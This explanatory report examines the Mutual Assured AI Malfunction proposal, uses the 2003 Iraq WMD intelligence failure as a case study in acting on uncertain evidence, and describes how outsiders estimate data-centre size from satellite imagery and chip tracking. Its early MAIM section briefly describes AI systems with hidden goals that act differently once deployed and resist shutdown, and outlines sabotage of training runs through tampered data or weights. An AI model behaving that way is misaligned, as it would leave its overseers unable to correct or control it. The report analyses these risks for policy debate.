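# Acting on uncertain intelligence about whether a foreign AI training run is dangerous

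## The proposal to threaten force over a training run, and what it requires a state to know

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to threaten or use force against a foreign weapons project when their intelligence about it is incomplete. Some strategists now expect the same problem to arise with artificial intelligence. They think a state may soon try to build an AI system powerful enough to endanger its rivals, and they propose that the rivals threaten to disable the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave this proposal its best-known form and its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear "mutual assured destruction". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

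A state that threatened force over a foreign training run would have to rely on what its intelligence services had collected about the run and what their analysts concluded from it.

### What a training run is, and why a rival might fear one

A current AI model consists of a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs its tasks well. A large run lasts weeks or months. Engineers measure its size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips carry out. Outsiders care about size because bigger runs have generally produced more capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that put the correlation between compute and scores on standard benchmarks above 95%. That correlation is a good guide to the general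 trend across many models, but a much weaker guide to whether a particular model will have a particular dangerous capability.

The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling plant. Data centres are used both to train AI and to run finished models for users. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that they also run financial, health and logistics systems, and that governments use them to keep critical services online. A satellite photograph of the roof is not enough to tell which of these activities is happening inside.

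A rival might fear, first, that the developer's state will control the product and use it. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages a state could gain. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example by using a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise their nuclear weapons, perhaps by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by building an effective missile defence.

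It is unclear whether AI could deliver any of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might calm foreign fears of such schemes, treats a "decisive strategic advantage" from AI as deeply uncertain on technical grounds, but still predicts that security officials abroad will worry about it more as AI improves. Officials who fear for their country's survival are unlikely to wait for proof that such an advantage is possible.

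The other fear is that the developer will lose control of the system. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a system for its behaviour but leaves the reasons for that behaviour largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so a system may act quite differently once it is in use. A very capable system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since a shutdown would stop it from achieving those goals.

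Hendrycks and colleagues think the gravest danger of this kind is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped progress up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts such a process at full speed. That is their own judgement, and others are less sure. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

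The two fears call for different intelligence. A government afraid of domination wants to know what its rival intends, and a promise it could trust would help. Even perfect proof of peaceful intent would do little to reassure a government afraid of an accident. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that even a state's allies would have grounds for grave concern if it began a recursion.

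### The argument for MAIM

MAIM is partly a description and partly a recommendation. The descriptive claim is that the leading AI powers already live under a mutual threat of sabotage, whether or not they recognize it. According to this argument, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can dominate its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they have a motive to stop the project.

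Rival states also have the means to sabotage a frontier training run, because it needs a huge site that nobody can cheaply hide or armour. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still attack it. A government that understands this should expect sabotage if it bids for dominance, and so should hold back. The hope is that the resulting stalemate would delay superintelligence while states work out better ways to check on one another.

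The threatened measures escalate in steps. The first is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or breaking into its staff's phones. The next is covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data or the weights, or hackers might quietly degrade the run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure, and a developer with a bad result may suspect an attack that never happened. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then physical attacks on the data centres, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and recommend better cyber tools partly so that states can avoid them.

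As a recommendation, MAIM calls for states to keep this situation stable by telling each other what their steps of escalation would be, building data centres far from cities, leaving them unfortified, and accepting inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat should apply to especially risky activities, above all a recursion, because a rival could not learn what would trigger the threat from a vague label such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across most tasks).

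The nuclear comparison can mislead here because MAIM demands far more of intelligence services than retaliation does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, lists MAIM among the proposals that adapt nuclear concepts to AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call the parallel a teaching device. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation, so a state acts after it has been attacked, whereas under MAIM it acts when it perceives a foreign project as an imminent threat, even if nobody has attacked anyone. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The rival therefore has to judge the danger of a project that is still unfinished.

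### Preventive force, pre-emptive force and deterrence

Strategists usually call force pre-emptive when it forestalls an attack that is about to begin, as when an enemy's army has massed on the border with orders to march. They call it preventive when it is used against a danger that may arise later. Writers on MAIM use both words. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja refer to "preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

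By the usual definitions, disabling a training run is preventive, because the model does not exist yet and its owner may never use it against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that sole possession of superintelligence is a threat to everyone else's existence, and that a state may justifiably respond to a bid for it. That may be right, but in reply to a critic who fears that events would move too fast, they also say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. A longer interval makes the threat of force more workable, but it also makes the danger harder to call imminent.

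Making a deterrent threat also requires different knowledge from carrying it out. Deterrence means shaping another state's view of the risks so that it chooses not to do something, and it works best when nobody attacks anything. A strike is the option left if deterrence fails. Deterrence depends on the rival believing that a forbidden run would probably be discovered and bring a response, while a state that wants to strike well has to be right about a particular run at a particular site.

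Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity about where the line is, which seems reasonable for deterrence. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that no rival appears willing to test the threshold. An order to attack cannot be ambiguous in the same way, because someone has to decide that a particular run has crossed the line. Critics dispute whether the threat would restrain a determined rival at all, but even if it usually worked, the state making it would eventually face that decision.

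### What the threatening state has to find out

Three questions stand between a suspicious building and a justified belief that it holds a dangerous project.

The size of the run depends on its chips, electricity and time. This is probably the easiest question to investigate from outside, because big data centres are hard to conceal.

A state would need to know what the run is for, because the same hardware can train a commercial chatbot, serve an existing one to millions of customers, or run AI systems that do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues care most about a fine distinction, between fully autonomous AI research and research in which AI merely assists. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents already matter so much to AI engineering that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may have begun. An observer would therefore be looking for the point at which people drop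 out of a process that is already heavily automated. That change happens in software and working habits, and leaves no obvious mark on the outside of a data centre.

Even the developer may not know how dangerous the trained model will be. Rendall and colleagues describe AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they call existing assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often wrong. Those assessments are of models that researchers can examine freely. A foreign intelligence service would be judging an unfinished model that it cannot examine.

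Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others, and the doubts compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts are 90% sure a run is as large as it looks. If it is, they think it is 70% likely to be for autonomous AI research, and if that is also true, they think it is 50% likely to produce something dangerous. Each judgement is at least 50% likely, but a government would be acting on all three together, and the probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%.

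Analysts can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm means judging a harmless run to be dangerous. A state might see a rival fill a new data centre with chips under tight security, infer a bid for superintelligence and cripple the site, then learn that the company was training a better customer assistant and guarding its trade secrets. The best-known false alarm about weapons led the United States and its allies to invade Iraq in 2003 over stockpiles that did not exist. A missed threat means judging a dangerous run to be harmless, or not seeing it. The rival might declare the same data centre a commercial service, which is true of most of its chips, and analysts might overlook the rest, on which AI systems are designing their own successors.

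With the same evidence, a state that acts on slighter suspicion will miss fewer dangerous runs but wreck more harmless ones, and a state that requires more certainty will do the reverse. Under MAIM, any capable rival may act on its own judgement, so the government quickest to suspect danger effectively sets the standard for all of them. Suppose five states each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm over the same harmless run, and judge independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real intelligence services share sources and repeat one another's mistakes, which would lower that figure, but it would still exceed the error rate of any one of them.

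### Where matters stand

MAIM remains a proposal by private authors, and as of late 2026 no government appears to have adopted it or announced a comparable threat over a training run. The idea has moved closer to policy debate, however. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the U.S. government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is more warlike than this recommendation to rehearse the decision. Stokes also wants the government to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which suggests that he does not think it has an adequate one now.

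States have already attacked data centres, though not to stop a training run. In March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's cloud-computing infrastructure at two sites in the United Arab Emirates and affected infrastructure near another in Bahrain, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Beg Iranian Security Chief to 'Do Some Target Practice'*. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) describes the Gulf facilities as mainly supporting civilian services such as banking and healthcare. Iran, which published a list of American technology companies' sites as targets, called them "functional extensions of adversarial power". Its later threats were also of retaliation. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* presents the April threat as conditional on the United States hitting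 Iranian civilian infrastructure, and Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) reports a threat conditional on another attack on Iran.

Winter-Levy, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), called the March strikes "a harbinger of what's to come". The strikes are strong evidence that commercial data centres are exposed to attack, but poor evidence about the harder part of MAIM, which is working out what a model will one day be able to do. Iran did not have to do that, because it was attacking an enemy's economy and military support in a war already under way. It needed to know who owned the buildings and where they were.

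## How intelligence on Iraq's weapons went wrong in 2003

The governments behind the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 said that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding his nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which searched the country afterwards, found only some chemical munitions made before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

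President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why the intelligence had been so poor. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) opens with a letter in which the members call the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, reconstructs the agencies' reasoning from their files and from interviews with the people involved.

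Most of those judgements appear in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. These estimates are the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessments, and their main findings carry confidence levels. The 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

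### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq occupied Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had seen no sign of a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run one, had worked on several ways of enriching uranium at once, and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought.

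Analysts had also missed most of Iraq's biological programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then admitted to having made 30,165 litres.

Analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding weapons and that they themselves tended to underestimate Iraq. Both conclusions were correct about the period before 1991. But in July 1991 Saddam ordered Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons, because inspections were more thorough than he had expected. Only a handful of people knew of the decision, and Iraq kept poor records of the destruction, so it later struggled to prove that the weapons were gone.

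The nuclear assessments stayed cautious for some years. Analysts thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it started, and in 1997 they admitted that they could not tell whether it had started. The inspectors left in 1998 after Saddam stopped them from working. A year later analysts still had no specific evidence of renewed nuclear work, though they noted that Iraq now had a better opportunity for it. As late as December 2000 they saw no major steps toward it. By 2002, however, they worried about another surprise like that of 1991, and because they had missed a threat before, they were more inclined to raise a false alarm.

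### The aluminium tubes

To make uranium usable in a bomb, a state has to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy.

The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which houses the American government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more probably meant as bodies for Iraq's 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Everyone agreed that the tubes *could* be used as centrifuge rotors, and the CIA stressed this agreement to senior officials. But the agreement settled very little, because the tubes could also be used as rocket bodies and the useful question was which purpose they fitted better.

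The CIA drew support from the National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the Army's experts on conventional weapons, which in September 2002 judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were rocket casings. Its analysts thought the walls were too thick and the manufacturing tolerances too strict. But the tubes matched those Iraq had used in its Nasser 81 rockets in 1996, including in wall thickness, and Iraq had declared its use of the same alloy to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The Department of Energy had circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, but NGIC's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not known them.

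The CIA could have checked the tubes itself against the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. One of its officers suggested getting the specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The argument about centrifuges was closer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, but inefficiently. A prototype that Iraq had built before the Gulf War, with help from German engineers, had four to five times the capacity of a centrifuge made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. CIA analysts replied, reasonably, that Iraq would build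 what it could, and that without extensive foreign help it had managed only aluminium designs. Their argument about the price was much less reasonable. The October estimate treated a payment of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase had high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube with looser tolerances.

The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau both dissented on the tubes but drew different conclusions. The State Department's analysts saw at most a limited effort to revive the nuclear programme. Energy's analysts still thought a revival was under way, because Iraq was trying to buy magnets and machinery, regrouping its nuclear scientists and, according to some reports, seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA agreed, but would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. Readers could not tell from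 the phrase "most agencies" that these agencies disagreed about the main reason for their shared conclusion. One Energy analyst later told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding.

After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the aluminium tubes. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to improve the rockets' poor accuracy, and partly because they feared their superiors. But shortly before the war Iraq had been accepting lower-quality, Iraqi-made tubes for the same rockets, which raised doubts about whether it needed such precise ones.

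### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad whom the agencies called Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but refused to let the Americans question him. The human-intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

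Analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically workable, and mobile laboratories made sense as a way to evade inspectors. His reports did much to move the agencies from judging that Iraq *could* have biological weapons to judging, in October 2002, that it *had* them.

None of this established that Curveball had seen what he described. The DIA's collectors thought of themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. Analysts could judge whether such a laboratory would work, but they could not find out whether he had ever been near one. Three other sources seemed to support him, with one report each. One came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts used it in the October estimate. Another source took back his story a year later.

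There were warnings about Curveball himself. An American who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover, and by early 2001 the foreign intelligence service handling him had called him "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that he behaved in some ways like a fabricator, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route his mobile laboratories supposedly took, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

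A CIA division chief said that in the autumn of 2002 a representative of the foreign service handling Curveball told him Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his reports. The representative added that his service would deny this if asked officially. In December, one of the division's officers argued at a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended him just as forcefully, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to her as the expert on the case. The official also knew that without Curveball, the judgement on biological weapons had one other human source and little else.

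Investigators in Iraq later learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. He had also been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA first took two captured trailers for mobile laboratories, but they were almost certainly equipment for making hydrogen. When the CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

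### The tanker trucks

For chemical weapons the agencies relied mainly on satellite photographs. In the spring of 2002 analysts noticed a distinctive kind of tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had regularly used these trucks in chemical weapons shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. The reasoning had four steps:

1. Samarra-type trucks were at the depots, along with other suspicious signs such as unusual security and freshly graded soil.
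2. These trucks accompany chemical weapons, so Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
3. It was moving so many that they must already have reached its forces.
4. For that to be true, Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

In the October estimate, the agencies stated that Iraq had resumed production. They put its stockpile, which nobody had seen, at between 100 and 500 tonnes, "much of it added in the last year". They had derived their previous range, 10 to 100 tonnes, largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons.

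The conclusion depended on the second step. The trucks might have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire, and a photograph could not rule that out. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites with help from its former commanders and concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

The apparent increase in activity may also have been partly due to the United States taking more pictures. It more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and it expanded coverage in March 2002, when analysts began to see more trucks. Some of the depots had not been regularly photographed before, so analysts had nothing to compare the new pictures with. Many analysts did not know that the coverage had changed.

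There was little open dissent about the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile. Two NGIC analysts later complained that the estimate had left out their view that the stockpile was still within the range given in earlier estimates, but the commission found that NGIC had passed up several chances to record its disagreement. A senior chemical weapons analyst also said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little. Curveball's reports of biological weapons laboratories changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. His invented laboratories thus made analysts more confident that unrelated trucks were evidence of chemical weapons.

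### How the doubts were lost

Senator Richard Durbin requested the estimate on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks, though such papers usually take several months. The agencies held one long meeting to agree on the text, where they might normally have held several.

The finished estimate contained many caveats, but a busy reader could easily miss them. The agencies stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before they admitted, on page 13, that they knew less about it than they had before the Gulf War. They called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, and attributed the judgement about mobile laboratories to multiple sources.

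Officials were also preparing an unclassified paper on Iraq, which the White House had requested in May. While trying to make the two texts agree, they removed phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgements. Similarly, the headlines in the president's daily intelligence briefings were sometimes more alarming than the articles beneath them, and a series of articles from the same source could look like mounting evidence.

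The British government published its own dossier on 24 September. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had been more careful than the CIA about the tubes, noting that there was no definitive intelligence that they were for a nuclear programme. The dossier nonetheless said that Iraq had sought "significant quantities" of uranium from Africa and could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. It did not make clear that the 45-minute report concerned battlefield weapons. The Butler Review, the main British inquiry, concluded in 2004 that the committee should not have used the report without explaining what it was believed to refer to (Jervis 2006, *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*). Robert Jervis, a political scientist, had led a small team studying the lessons of the Iraq failure.

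Bush repeated the uranium claim to Congress on 28 January 2003 and attributed it to the British. For more than three months, the American government had held documents about a supposed uranium sale by Niger. State Department analysts had warned that the documents might be fake, but the CIA had not yet tried to authenticate them.

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February. He and his staff had spent days removing claims they thought weak from the speech, but they kept the claim about mobile laboratories. Nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball, or that another of his sources was a known fabricator. A DIA official who knew about the fabricator attended two of the preparatory meetings without realising that the material being discussed came from that source.

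The CIA division chief says he warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, about Curveball before Powell's speech, and mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember the warning, and Tenet said the subject had not come up. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form. It also noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials put it in writing and passed it up the chain of command.

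Agreement among allied governments made the case look stronger than it was. Intelligence services exchanged reports without naming their sources, so several countries' assessments could rely on the same informant and appear to confirm one another. France's president, Jacques Chirac, was one of the few doubters. He remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other", according to a memoir by the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, that Jervis cites.

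### Why finding nothing changed so few minds

In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA explained why nobody had found the mobile laboratories: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." UNSCOM was the UN inspection team of the 1990s. Similarly, when Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and NGIC called this a cover story and treated the denial as evidence of guilt.

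This reasoning was partly right. A country that is good at hiding weapons can defeat a search, so an empty site is only weak evidence that it has none. But it is still evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts are 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that a search would miss such weapons 70% of the time. If there are no weapons, the search will always find nothing. After one empty search their confidence should fall to about 86%, and after five independent ones to about 60%:

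(0.9 × 0.7⁵) / (0.9 × 0.7⁵ + 0.1) ≈ 0.60

One good hiding method might defeat every search, so real searches are not independent and confidence should fall more slowly than this. But a search that finds nothing should never raise confidence. Between 2000 and 2002, American analysts became more certain that Iraq had banned weapons, without finding any.

In 12 years the agencies produced no analytical paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had none, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss their reports as disinformation. One source came close to the real explanation when he said that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because that would be suicidal in the Middle East.

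The UN would lift economic sanctions only if Iraq disarmed, and the sanctions were ruining the country. But Saddam had used chemical weapons to repel Iranian attacks in the 1980s, and he believed that his arsenal had helped keep the Americans out of Baghdad in 1991. He did not want Iran to learn that it was gone. So he got rid of the weapons and behaved as though he might still have them, obstructing inspectors even when there was nothing incriminating to find. He did not tell his senior military officers that the weapons were gone until December 2002, and some still believed in March 2003 that Iraq had chemical weapons in reserve.

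### What the inspectors reported

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and quickly weakened the nuclear case. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. When the United States finally handed over the Niger documents, the agency immediately recognised them as forgeries. They contained forged signatures and wrong job titles, and one referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme.

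Blix, whose inspectors covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, reported the same day that they had found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories. But Iraq had still not accounted for some of its old stocks, and he said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

With a few months' access, inspectors had already contradicted two of the most specific claims in the American case. These reports did not prove that Iraq had disarmed, because inspectors could determine whether a document was genuine or what a particular tube was suited for, but could not search every building in the country.

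### Competing explanations

The WMD Commission blamed poor collection, bad analysis and a failure to tell policymakers how much of the analysis was assumption. It accepted that analysts could reasonably suspect that Saddam still had weapons, but criticised them for becoming so sure that they stopped testing the suspicion. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee described the problem as "groupthink". The term fits only loosely, because the psychologist Irving Janis popularised it for small, close-knit groups whose members suppress their doubts. The belief in Iraqi weapons spread across many agencies and countries, and two American departments put their doubts about the aluminium tubes in writing.

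The Butler Review found that the British government had not deliberately distorted the intelligence, but judged that its dossier had stretched the available intelligence to its limits. The review recommended that the Joint Intelligence Committee not publish assessments under its own name again.

Jervis criticizes the inquiries as well as the agencies. He thinks the investigators relied too much on hindsight and were no better than the analysts at making comparisons or testing other explanations. In his view, it was plausible to infer that Iraq had the weapons, and the agencies' mistake was to be so certain of it. Better methods might therefore have led to the same wrong conclusion, but with less confidence. He notes that Israeli intelligence assigned a team to argue the opposite case, and that its arguments persuaded nobody. The commission comes close to agreeing with him when it concedes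 that analysts would probably not have changed their conclusions even if they had taken Iraq's politics into account.

That seems the most convincing account of the analysis. It also means, uncomfortably for anyone who must act on intelligence, that even an honest estimate in 2002 might have been wrong about the weapons. Such an estimate might have said that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons, that the evidence was thin and mostly old, and that the agencies had no reliable source inside the programmes. It would still have given the president a much better idea of the risk he was taking.

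Other critics blame political pressure. Every analyst whom the commission questioned denied changing a judgement because of it, and the commissioners found no evidence that anyone had. These denials are decent evidence that nobody gave orders, but weaker evidence against pressure that analysts absorbed without noticing. The Energy analyst's remark is one sign of such pressure. Another is the "zeitgeist" described by the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, in which analysts increasingly expected war. But pressure from the Bush administration cannot be the whole explanation, because analysts began raising their estimates of Iraq's biological programme in 2000, before Bush took office, and foreign intelligence services made similar mistakes.

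The intelligence may have made little difference to the decision to invade. Paul Pillar, who was the intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia at the time, later argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used intelligence to justify it. The commission could not settle this, because its mandate did not cover how policymakers used what the agencies told them. If Pillar is right, a better estimate would not have prevented the invasion, though it might have made the war harder to justify to the public.

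### What Iraq suggests about other dual-use programmes

Much of the trouble came from equipment that had civilian or conventional military uses as well as forbidden ones. Analysts saw that Iraq could use such equipment for forbidden weapons and concluded too readily that it meant to. In one case, Iraq tried to buy American mapping software for its small drones, and the October estimate treated this as a strong sign that Iraq was considering attacks on the United States. Iraqi officials later told the ISG that the software had come as part of a package with the autopilots.

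Analysts looking for a dangerous training run could make the same mistake about the chips in a data centre. They could also repeat the error over the trucks, because a government that starts watching a rival's data centres more closely will see more construction and more security even if the rival has changed nothing. If its analysts come to believe that the rival is hiding a project, they may struggle to say what evidence would change their minds.

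The agencies did better on Iraq's missiles. They correctly judged that Iraq was building some that could fly further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed, although they got several details wrong and mistakenly believed that Iraq had kept a hidden force of Scuds. A missile's range is a physical property that analysts can estimate from its design and test flights. The purpose of a tube or a drone was much harder to establish from outside, and the same is probably true of a training run.

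The Iraq case does not show how often intelligence of this kind is wrong, because people study it for having been a disaster. The WMD Commission also reported some solid intelligence successes elsewhere. The case also does not show that governments should always discount alarming estimates, since the same agencies had greatly underestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 1990.

The Iraq case may make mistakes look easier to discover than they would be with AI. The Americans occupied Iraq, searched the sites, questioned the engineers and eventually learned that they had been wrong. A government that sabotaged a training run would leave no finished model to test, and might never find out whether it had stopped anything dangerous.

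## Estimating how large a foreign training run is and what it is for

An intelligence service has to work out the size and purpose of a foreign training run from indirect signs: the building, its chips, its staff, and what the staff write or say to one another. Private researchers already collect and publish some of this evidence, and their work gives a fair idea of how much an outsider can learn. Governments have better satellites and can also spy, but their evidence has many of the same gaps.

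### Buildings, cooling and power

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. By late 2026 it covered 99 sites. The smallest use less than 50 megawatts (MW), enough for a small city, and the largest use more than 1,000 MW.

Epoch AI's staff usually start from a hint, such as a news report, planning document or social media post, and then search satellite images of the area. In one example from their *Methodology*, they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, looked for freshly cleared land there, found some likely buildings and matched them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

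Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Its cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof and look from above like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators sit in a row beside the building, and a substation connects it to the grid.

The cooling units also give a measure of size, because the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI's staff count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and work back to the power available for computing:

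computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. The number of chips is the result divided by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

The method can also fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

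A Chinese example shows how much an outsider can infer from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. In June 2025 the images showed coloured smears on the first building's cooling towers. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a coloured smear here means that a fan is turning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above some of those towers, but none above the towers of another building, which still had a crane over it. By May that building's fans were turning too, and there were cars outside. Epoch AI estimates that by August the site had 170 MW of computing power, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that analysts often use as a unit for comparing sites.

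Photographs of the outside of a data center don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the type from the owner, the date and what was on the market. At Horinger, it assumed the chips were two of Huawei's own designs. It also relied on a report of how full the racks in the area were. A mistake about the chips or the racks would change the estimate even if the power figure were correct.

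Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits that list the number and capacity of a site's generators. Elsewhere such documents may be missing, so analysts have to rely more on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

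### Chip purchases and smuggling

A state needs chips to train a large model, so the number it has obtained limits the size of the training run it could carry out. The most advanced chips are easier to track than most goods because only a few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

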